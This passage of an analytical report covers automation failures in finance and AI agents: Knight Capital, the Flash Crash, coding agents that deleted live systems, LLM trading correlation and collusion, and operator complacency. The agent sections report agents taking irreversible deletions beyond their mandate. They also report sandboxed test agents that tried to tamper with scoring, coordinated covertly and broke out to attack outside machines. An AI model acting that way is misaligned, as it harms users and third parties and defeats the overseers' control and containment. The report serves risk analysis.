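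The formula counts only harm caused by failures and assumes no loss when harm doesn't occur. The simulated cars that blocked a motorway ramp did what their reward encouraged, so their behaviour counts as a failure only if the operator's definition of failure includes bad objectives. Stopping a system can also be expensive, as the shutdown of NATS's flight plan software showed.

P(F) must also be the same at every level of automation. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that this may be untrue, since a company might test its most autonomous systems more carefully, or expose them to more unusual cases. They set A to the highest of three scores, which measure how much the system decides for itself, how hard it is to override and how slowly people detect its failures. A system that decides everything alone therefore scores 1, and adding an off switch would not lower its score.

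A larger problem is that the average loss does not depend on A. A failure that runs for 45 minutes usually costs more than one that runs for five. The formula is easy to repair by letting severity depend on automation as well:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H, A].

Srivastava and Sah also argue that companies spend too much on accurate models and too little on controls. The formula alone does not support this. Because its terms multiply, halving the chance of failure reduces the expected loss as much as halving the chance that a failure causes harm. The better investment is whichever chance costs less to halve, and they leave collecting real data on that to future work.

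### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The program that failed followed hand-written rules and contained no AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, investigated. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, set out in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

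Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter used to stop Power Peg once it had traded all the shares a customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg with no working way to stop. Knight did not test whether the function still worked after the change.

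In July 2012 Knight was preparing to join a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg, and reused the marker in customers' orders that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to be done.

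When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. On the eighth, the marker switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges no matter how many shares it had already traded. In response to 212 small customer orders, Knight traded more than 397 million shares, an average of nearly 1.9 million per order.

After about 45 minutes, Knight held $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others, and would have to buy them back. Its own trading had moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions. Srivastava and Sah give the loss as $440 million, which was Knight's early estimate.

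Knight had a warning before trading began. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. No software enforced the limit, and the monitoring screen did not display it. If the positions grew at an even rate, the account passed $2 million within the first second. The screen also fell behind during heavy trading, when staff most needed accurate figures.

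Knight's technology staff then looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made the problem worse, because those servers began running Power Peg too.

A loss of $460 million in 45 minutes is about $10 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the trading after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million. The loss might have been even lower, because the failed repair later increased the unwanted trading and because large positions are harder to sell without moving the price.

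The first unwanted trade counts as harm, so even a quick stop would have left P(H | F, A) close to 1. It would have saved money by reducing the severity, which is why the formula needs the extra A. Srivastava and Sah instead assume that a five-minute stop and human approval of unusual orders would have cut P(H | F, A) to 15%, for an expected loss of $74 million. On their figures, better testing would have cut the expected loss to $45 million, which weakens their argument for spending on controls first. They also infer from the loss that the software update had a 98% chance of failing, but one failure cannot show that failure was almost certain.

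Knight's staff had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. The router handled at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares, and disconnecting it would have disrupted orders that customers were waiting for. Staff who have to weigh that disruption for the first time during an emergency will naturally look for a repair that avoids it. Unlike Knight, NATS had at least decided in advance when its software should stop.

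Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk carried on using test data after a weekend exercise. The firm changed the system involved, but the SEC found that it did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

In the Flash Crash, US share prices fell and largely recovered in about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. Most of the automated traders involved were rule-based programs, and much of the harm came from programs that were following their owners' instructions.

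The official explanation is in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. At 2:32 pm, with markets already nervous about Greece's debts, a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of that size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

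High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. These firms try not to hold much for long, and at about 2:41 they started selling too. Other buyers were scarce, so the programs resold the contracts to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

This resale raised the trading volume, which caused the fund company's program to sell faster. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If automated traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 50,000, the program will try to sell 4,500, even if no new investor wants to buy. On an ordinary day, trading volume is a reasonable proxy for the number of willing buyers, but it became a bad one when the same contracts were changing hands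 repeatedly.

Many trading firms had set their programs to pause after sharp price movements, so that staff could check whether the data were right. Each pause protected the firm but removed a possible buyer from the market. The total value of waiting orders to buy E-minis fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of its level that morning. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000, because the only offers left were placeholders that nobody had expected to use.

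At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-mini trading for five seconds. That is barely enough time for a person to read an alert, but a program can withdraw or place thousands of orders in it. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Many shares kept falling for a little longer, but most were back near their earlier prices by 3:00 pm. The timing suggests the pause helped, although one episode can't show what would have happened without it.

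Researchers still disagree about the cause. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used records of individual E-mini trades, and their emphasis changed as they revised the paper. In 2011, they concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse by how they responded to the selling. In a 2014 revision, the researchers attributed this to the traders' demand for immediate trades ahead of slower participants. In the final version, they stressed that these firms' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. The findings are compatible, because a strategy that does little harm on a normal day can deepen a crash even if it doesn't change.

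CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, objected to the blame placed on the fund company, pointing out that the order made up less than 9% of E-mini trading while it was running. By the official timeline, the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts when the price reached its lowest point, so it did more than half of its selling during the recovery. The order may have started the fall, but selling on that scale did not always push the price down.

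*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, puts more weight on the links between markets. E-minis trade in Chicago, while funds that follow the same index trade on stock exchanges. Traders normally buy wherever the price is lower and sell wherever it is higher, which spreads the effect of a large sale across both markets. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that this trading broke down, so the selling hit a smaller market than usual. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large E-mini orders that he intended to cancel, some of them on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is also disputed.

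E-mini prices fell by more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before the pause. Specialists have since spent years debating the cause, so nobody at the exchange could have established it in time to choose a remedy. A safeguard for a market this fast has to respond to the price movement itself.

### Amazon's coding agent, December 2025

AI agents can now do work that was once too varied to automate, including repairing the computers that businesses depend on. A coding agent writes software and, with the right access, can run commands on the live systems that serve customers.

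In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Amazon's Kiro agent make changes to a live system. According to a Financial Times report, described in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the system's whole environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. The newspaper's sources said that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineer using them, and that the engineer did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

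Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before every action.

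The two accounts mostly concern different parts of the same failure. If the newspaper's sources are right, the agent wrongly chose a drastic remedy for a live service. Its permissions then wrongly allowed it to act without a second approval. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary program with the same access could have caused the same outage. But access settings only determine which actions are possible, and Amazon did not claim that the engineer had asked for a deletion. After the outage, Amazon began requiring a colleague's review before anyone changes live systems. This is a sensible way to reduce P(H | F, A), and it would help whether the bad idea came from a person or an agent.

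The Financial Times reported a second outage, involving another AWS tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee told the newspaper that the outages were small but entirely foreseeable. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false.

Three weeks after that rebuttal, Amazon published another, this time about outages on its shopping site. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) presented the two rebuttals as a sign that the company was coping rather than informing. Amazon said that AI-written code had caused none of the outages and that only one had involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The tool did not need permission to change anything because the engineer made the change. Amazon added that its systems had let the engineer's mistake spread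 further than it should have.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, a small American company, makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find the records of customers who had come to collect their cars. Of the documented agent cases, this is the closest to transport, although it affected bookings and not the control of vehicles.

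The agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for tests, when it ran into a problem with login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*. When the company's founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy and had not checked. Crane published the reply, which Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reproduced. The reply is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model writes such an explanation after the event and can produce a convincing one whether or not it is accurate.

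Business Today also reported that the agent had misread an instruction to clean up unused resources, which is hard to reconcile with the agent's statement that nobody had asked it to delete anything. In both accounts, the agent made an irreversible change based on a guess.

That guess led to a disaster because of the agent's permissions. The agent used an access token, a digital key, that PocketOS had meant for a narrow purpose but that also allowed deletions throughout the company's account with Railway, its cloud provider. Railway's system carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation. The backups were on the same volume as the live data, so they were deleted too, much as NATS's backup failed on the same flight plan as its main system.

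The agent's instructions at PocketOS prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. But a written instruction only makes a language model less likely to run such a command, whereas an access token without delete permission can't be used to delete anything. Techzine also concluded that rules in prompts are not enforceable controls.

A single command did all the damage, so faster monitoring would not have saved the database. At Knight, the loss built up over 45 minutes. Protection against such a command requires either an approval step before it runs or a backup that cannot be deleted with the same key. The lasting damage is uncertain. Techzine reported that the latest backup was months old and that some data could not be fully recovered, while Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reported that PocketOS got its data back two days later.

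In July 2026 a newer model, Claude Opus 5, made a similar mistake when it took a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). Backups restored only part of the data. As well as the agent's mistake, Antipov drew attention to the unlimited permissions that the developer had given it.

Nobody knows how common such accidents are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells software for controlling agents, so it benefits from a high count, but companies also have good reason not to report their accidents. Even with a complete count, calculating P(F) would require knowing how many tasks agents finished safely.

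### Agents that found their own way out

The agents at Amazon and PocketOS used access that people had given them, on purpose or by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond the access they had been given. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, the company had assigned about 700 agents to ExploitGym, a test of their ability to attack computer systems. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access.

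Some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. The agents used an internal store of software packages as a message board to share discoveries and divide up the work. Some tried to interfere with the scoring of the test. The agents also found a way onto the internet. Between 8 and 13 July, without being told to, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and ran their own code on 41 live machines there.

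The agents tried to succeed in the test by means that OpenAI had sought to rule out. OpenAI attributed the breach to misaligned behaviour, meaning that the agents pursued a goal in ways it had not intended. The company also made mistakes in containing them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic blamed their incidents largely on small operational mistakes that left a route to the internet open, and on tasks that were too hard or impossible.

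The permissions error was more obvious in Meta's case. Irregular, an outside testing firm, accidentally gave one of Meta's models internet access during a security test. The model exploited a flaw in a third party's service and changed another company's internal systems. It did not need to escape the test environment to attack a real company, because it already had internet access.

The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* describes two approaches to preventing such incidents. Alignment research aims to make agents reliably pursue what their developers intend, while control research tries to limit the harm when they do not. In the formula, alignment lowers P(F) and control lowers P(H | F, A). The Hugging Face breach is a reason to doubt that operators can manage the two separately, because the agents' failure included getting around the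 controls. A more capable agent could therefore raise P(H | F, A) even if its operator changed no settings.

The breach also lasted days rather than seconds. OpenAI conceded that warning signs in the preceding weeks, like the 97 emails at Knight, could have led it to respond sooner. Such signs are also hard to find afterwards. According to ITPro, Anthropic used an AI agent to search 141,000 transcripts of its models' tests and reported three incidents, then discovered in August that the search had missed a fourth. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have affected.

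In its November 2026 record, the Bank of England wrote that recent incidents had shown a growing risk of agents acting against the intentions of their developers and users, both alone and in groups. The Bank did not name the incidents, but its reference to agents working together fits the Hugging Face breach better than any other well-documented case. None of the incidents described here took place inside a bank, and few UK financial firms have given agents broad autonomy so far. The Bank called for robust access controls and monitoring, and for rigorous testing by specialists such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Access controls would probably have saved PocketOS's database. They are less certain to stop agents that look for ways around them, so a bank would also need someone who reads the warnings and has the authority to disconnect an agent even before anyone understands what it is doing.

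## AI systems that make the same mistake together

Access controls limit what one agent can do, but they are little help when thousands of agents, each within its limits, make the same trade on the same day. Financial markets had this problem long before AI. In October 1987, US fund managers held $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, which used formulas to sell shares as prices fell (Kohli, 2026, *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*). One fund can limit its losses by selling early in a fall, as long as someone else is buying. When many funds did this, they pushed prices down further and triggered more selling. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 23% on 19 October, though economists disagree about how much portfolio insurance contributed.

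AI systems can also make the same errors of judgement. If a thousand investors misjudge the value of a share, some too high and others too low, their mistakes largely cancel and the price ends up about right. But a thousand copies of one language model, given the same news, may all overestimate the share's value.

### The correlation floor

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, worked out how much of the error remains. They split each AI agent's trade into two parts. One is a response to the gap between the asset's price and its true value, such as buying a share worth $120 when it costs $100. The rest is a response to anything else, including recent price trends, the agent's remaining cash and the tone of the news. When N agents trade, the variance of the average of this second part is

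(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²,

where σ² is the variance for a single agent and ρ is the average correlation between two agents. The first term shrinks as more agents join. The second does not depend on N, so it sets a floor.

In the researchers' data, σ² was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so ρ was about 0.48. The table shows the formula's results for those figures.

| Number of models | Variance | Variance if independent | Equivalent number of independent models |
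|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0002 | 2.1 |

Adding models beyond the first few has almost no benefit, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about two independent ones. Other studies also find strong correlation. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Ross and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models, which agreed on roughly 60% of their wrong answers.

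To estimate ρ, Ross and colleagues asked seven language models to trade in 64 scenarios with different price gaps, trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's answers over five attempts. A single attempt would vary more, which would lower ρ but not change the floor. They then removed the part of the averages that the price gap explained and compared the remainder for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs of models that were more capable on general tests matched more closely. Capability and whether the two models came from the same company together explained about half of the variation between pairs.

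Capable models may find the same patterns because companies train them on overlapping data, or develop similar habits because companies train them to give answers that people like. The researchers did not test either explanation. Agreement is also not always a mistake. If two models respond to a price trend in the same sensible way, this method still counts their shared response towards the floor. The evidence for the link with capability is also limited, since all 21 pairs come from seven models, none of them among the strongest now available.

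### A market that reads the same news

Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market with one asset. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through the simulation and dropped to 90 at the two-thirds mark. Each market mixed copies of a single model with traders who bought and sold at random, and the price moved in proportion to net buying. The AI agents could see an estimate of the true value.

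As AI agents replaced random traders, the price tracked the true value more closely. In markets with only AI agents, it was off by 1.3 to 2.1 on average, depending on the model, and the model that traded most heavily on price gaps did best. The agents' similarity helped here because they agreed on something accurate. But random traders are a weak comparison. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested AI traders in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both propose prices, and found that prices settled at the competitive level less reliably than with human traders.

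In another version, every agent read the same eight comments in each round, all calling the estimate 25 to 30% too high and urging agents to use a lower one. Suppose the estimate is 120 and the price is 100. An agent that trusts the estimate buys, but one that believes it is 25% too high puts the value at 96 and sells. When all the traders were AI agents, the average error was five to seven times as large as when they were all random traders. Orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, moved the price in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

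The experiment is good evidence that a shared source can turn a helpful crowd into a harmful one, but weaker evidence that similarity between models is dangerous. The researchers gave every agent the same false comments, so even very different models could have made the same mistake. They also did not test people, who might have believed eight commentators in a row too. They ran each condition only three times and did not vary the number of agents to see whether a floor appeared. In a real market, investors with better information could profit by buying the underpriced asset, which would reduce the error if they had enough money.

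### Do language models follow the crowd?

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, seems to be evidence against this. Hansen and Lee repeated a 2009 experiment with four language models in place of the original 32 London finance professionals. The experiment tests for herding, which here means ignoring your own information to follow earlier traders.

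The asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and eight traders act in turn. Each trader sees the earlier trades and a private signal, white for a high value and blue for a low one, that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at 50. A formula raises it after each purchase and lowers it after each sale, so that it reflects everything the earlier trades reveal about the asset's value. The best strategy is therefore always to buy on white and sell on blue.

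The models did so in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. They made the same trade regardless of their signal in 9% of decisions, compared with 19% for the professionals, and the models' trades in those cases always went against the crowd. In another version, the price moves too slowly, so following earlier traders can be profitable. The models followed their own signals 97% of the time in that version, compared with 51% for the professionals. They never herded, although herding would have been the best choice in more than a third of their decisions.

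Hansen and Lee easily changed this by telling the models each time herding was the best choice. The models then herded in 47% of decisions in the slow-price version, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A bank would want higher earnings, so its trading agents might herd more than general-purpose models do.

The models also avoided herding partly because they shared a mistake. After two purchases, the price is 84. A third trader with a white signal should combine it with the evidence of those purchases, value the asset at about 93 and buy. A model that ignores the earlier trades values it at 70, because its signal is right 70% of the time, and sells. Hansen and Lee found this mistake in nearly two thirds of the explanations the models gave for their decisions.

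### Why the results are compatible

Each of Hansen and Lee's agents had its own signal, so an agent that relied on its signal added new information to the price. But Ross and colleagues' agents all read the same comments, so relying on them made the agents act alike. Agents with the same reason to sell can all sell at once, even if they never copy one another.

Agents with the same model and instructions do not always make the same decision. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulated a fund whose investors have more reason to withdraw their money when others do. When the fund was neither clearly sound nor clearly weak, language models with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do, and only some withdrew. Their decisions became more consistent when each received a slightly different private estimate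 of the fund's condition, because the estimates helped them form similar expectations of one another. The mix of shared and private information therefore matters at least as much as the choice of model.

Instructions also affect how AI agents trade. For *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market and gave GPT-4o agents instructions such as looking for undervalued shares or following price trends. The agents followed their instructions even when this lost them money. Hansen and Lee similarly found that their models traded in much the same way whether the experiment's currency was worthless or worth £1 million a unit.

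In one of Lopez-Lira's tests, eight agents traded a share with an expected dividend of $1.40 a round when cash earned 5% interest, which made the share worth 1.40 / 0.05 = $28. When the price started at $14, it rose towards $28. When it started at $56, it was still far above $28 after 15 rounds. Two agents were told to be optimistic and none to be pessimistic, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on losses to correct a bad strategy. A person who keeps losing money usually tries something else, but agents with similar instructions at many firms might all keep using the same losing strategy until someone changed the instructions.

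### Learning to collude

Trading programs can also learn to act together in a way that benefits them at other investors' expense. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators with private information about an asset's value. The speculators were programs that learned how much to trade by reinforcement learning and did not use language models.

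A large trade can earn a speculator more immediately, but it moves the price, which reveals some of what the speculator knows and leaves less profit for the others. Competing speculators therefore trade so heavily that they could all earn more if they all held back. The trading programs learned to hold back without agreement, communication or intent.

How they did so depended on the market. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored information about the asset's value, an unusual price was a fairly clear sign that another program had traded too heavily. The programs learned to respond by trading heavily themselves, which made it unprofitable for any program to do so first. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy.

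Under other conditions, the programs traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose, for example, that a cautious trade always earns $10, while an aggressive one either earns $40 or loses $16, with equal probability, for an average of $12. A program that loses on its first aggressive trade may stop making such trades and never correct its low estimate of their value. A program that wins will try again, so it has a chance to correct its overestimate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, a flaw Dou and colleagues call over-pruning bias. Programs that share this flaw tend to abandon aggressive trades together, which raises their profits as a group.

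Anand and colleagues found a similar flaw in programs trained by reinforcement learning to invest in funds, but in this case the flaw hurt the programs themselves. After a few defaults, they kept withdrawing from funds when they would have done better to stay. The researchers' language models, which reasoned about average returns rather than learning from losses, were largely unaffected.

Collusion makes prices less informative and can make it harder for other investors to trade without moving the price. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objected that collusion means a secret agreement, which Dou and colleagues themselves rule out. The objection to the word is fair, but the behaviour harms other investors in the same way whatever it is called. Without messages or a plan, investigators also have less evidence to find.

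It is unclear how easily programs would learn this in a real market. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated two firms whose algorithms set prices for competing products. The algorithms could settle on high prices within 50,000 rounds, but in only 36% of simulations they learned punishments that made a one-round price change unprofitable. That many rounds would take about 14 hours at one decision a second, or 137 years at one a day. Trading programs are fast enough to complete them, but a real market would keep changing while they learned.

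New work by Dou and Goldstein suggests that AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall (Knowledge at Wharton, *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*, 2026). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that autonomous trading agents could collude and amplify volatility (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

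### How far would diversity help?

Using a wider range of AI models might reduce correlated mistakes, but Ross and colleagues doubt that it would address the main cause. They found no significant difference in correlation between pairs of models from the same company and pairs from different companies. However, they list eight models, two from each of four companies, so a test with seven of them has only three same-company pairs, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect.

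Hansen and Lee found that when they used red for the good signal and green for the bad one, reversing the usual association, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold on good news and bought on bad news every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model from the same company, was unaffected. A market made up entirely of the older model would have moved in the wrong direction. Mixing models would have diluted the mistake, because some traders would have traded the other way.

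A mix of models can remove only the correlation that comes from the models. Suppose 40% of the variance is shared by models of one family, 40% is shared by all agents because they read the same news or run out of cash at the same time, and 20% is unique to each agent. The floor is then 80% of σ² if every agent uses the same family and falls to 40% with many families, but adding more families cannot lower it below that.

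Getting below that requires different information. In the misleading-commentary experiment, agents that read other sources could have traded against the error. In practice, investors can vary their sources only so much, because a company publishes one set of annual results and every investor should use it. Shared information also improved prices when it was accurate. Firms could gain more from varying their sources of opinion and checking surprising claims against a source that does not repeat the same reports.

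Different instructions help if they change what an agent does. Lopez-Lira's agents behaved differently when told to follow different strategies. Hansen and Lee instead gave models characters to play, such as a person partly driven by greed and fear or a professional trader, and found that the models traded much the same way in every role. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents swapped books on behalf of the company's employees, and the choice of model affected the outcome of negotiations more than the instructions did. A firm should therefore test whether its varied instructions produce varied trades.

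Kohli's simulation points to another target, the automatic rules that decide when to sell. In the simulation, AI agents manage clients' savings, and some of the agents sell when prices become volatile or after a large loss. Spreading clients across more AI providers changed the size of the worst market-wide sell-offs by only 0.2%, because the agents' opinions mostly moved money from one stock to another. The sell-offs shrank by 63%, with no measurable cost to clients, when the agents had different selling thresholds, spread their trades over several days and faced a limit on their share of trading.

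Those agents use equations rather than real language models, so the small effect of changing providers depends on how Kohli chose to represent the agents' opinions. The simulation also assumes, rather than measures, a correlation of 0.48 between models, so its close match to the value implied by Ross and colleagues' figures is not separate evidence of how alike the models are. Still, the conclusion fits the 1987 crash, in which the funds shared a selling rule, even if they disagreed about everything else.

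Firms have little reason to provide this diversity themselves, because each wants the most capable model and would gain little by choosing a worse one to make the market safer.

The same problem could affect air traffic, because the company behind the FAA's SMART tool sells a similar product to airlines. If both products use the same model or weather data, an airline that checks an FAA reroute against its own software may get the same wrong answer. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, compared with 35% if the correlation is 0.3. A slightly less accurate forecast from an unrelated source could therefore be the better check.

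### Project Logos

Real markets offer little evidence so far because few AI agents trade on their own. The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* reported that agents acting for the bank BNY and for Microsoft negotiated a trade in US government bonds in November 2026, but people approved it. Traders interviewed for *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, found no studies of how large numbers of them affect a market.

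Investors who all take the same advice from AI can make correlated trades well before AI agents place orders. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors, 62% of whom used AI tools for investment decisions. In September 2026, one provider accounted for 80.5% of chatbot use worldwide.

In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, launched a project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to test AI portfolio managers in a simulated market. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), it will compare managers that run on language models with others that follow fixed rules. The partners want to know how the AI managers interpret information, divide money between assets and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. They also plan to study whether stress amplifies the correlation and which interventions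 change the managers' behaviour.

BIS plans a working prototype and a report, but it lists the project as ongoing and appears to have published no results. A useful test would put several language models in the same market. Ross and colleagues, Hansen and Lee, and Lopez-Lira each used only one model at a time, so their experiments could not directly test whether a mixture is safer.

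## Why people monitoring automation miss its failures

FAA managers can decline any reroute that SMART suggests, and people approved the bond trade that AI agents negotiated for BNY and Microsoft. Human review prevents a bad decision only if the person notices that the software is wrong. People often miss errors in software that is usually right, a problem psychologists knew about long before people supervised AI.

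### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants and on flight decks. Designers often automate because they think human operators are unreliable, but they still leave operators the tasks that they could not work out how to automate. These tasks tend to be rare and difficult, and operators get less practice at them than they did when they ran the plant by hand.

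In studies Bainbridge cited, even highly motivated people could keep watching a display for only about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

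Companies often install a computer because it can process more information than a person can, and faster. The person supervising it therefore can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This is true of a traffic manager reviewing a SMART reroute, for example.

Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. An autopilot might counter an increasing fuel imbalance until it reaches its limit and disengages, leaving the pilot with an aircraft that is already hard to fly. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously, but the failures of learned models are often hard to notice because their wrong forecasts look plausible.

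### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less closely because it usually works. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation without checking it against other evidence. Suppose an air traffic controller has an aid that highlights aircraft on course to pass too close together. A complacent controller stops scanning the screen and so misses a pair that the aid has also missed. A controller shows automation bias by passing on the aid's recommendation to turn an aircraft towards a third one, even though the third is in plain view.

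Researchers distinguish omission errors, where a person fails to act because the automation gave no prompt, from commission errors, where a person acts on a wrong prompt. According to the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, automation bias can produce both kinds of error, and it overlaps with complacency because both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency and bias affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent bias. Teams can show bias too, so adding a second reviewer may help less than an employer expects.

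The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy, because an extra alarm may help a controller who is looking elsewhere but will do little for one who reads only the aid's recommendation.

### Testing people with faulty aids

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In four 30-minute sessions on a personal computer flight simulation, 40 participants tracked a target by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the routine detected was constant for some participants, either low or high, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

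When monitoring was their only task, participants caught the misses very efficiently, regardless of how the routine's reliability varied. It is mildly encouraging that participants in this experiment were able to spot the failures. But when other tasks competed for their attention, they paid too little of it to a routine that behaved predictably, and an employer who automates so that one person can do more work is unlikely to let that person only monitor.

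Professional controllers have shown a similar weakness. In later simulations, experienced controllers used an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft whose pilots had more freedom to choose their routes. A reliable aid improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. But when the aid was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting one conflict than when they worked without it. Because this finding comes from a single conflict, it shows that an aid can leave experts worse off than no aid, but not how often this happens.

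In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. As automation took over more of a task, routine performance improved, but people coped worse with failures and understood less of what was happening. These harms were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, and Wickens (2021) compares it to felling a tree in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*.

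Newer experiments in simulated air traffic control partly support it. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes a test of 204 students, half of whom used a lower degree of automation and half a higher one. Those with the higher degree were slower to fix conflicts that the automation missed.

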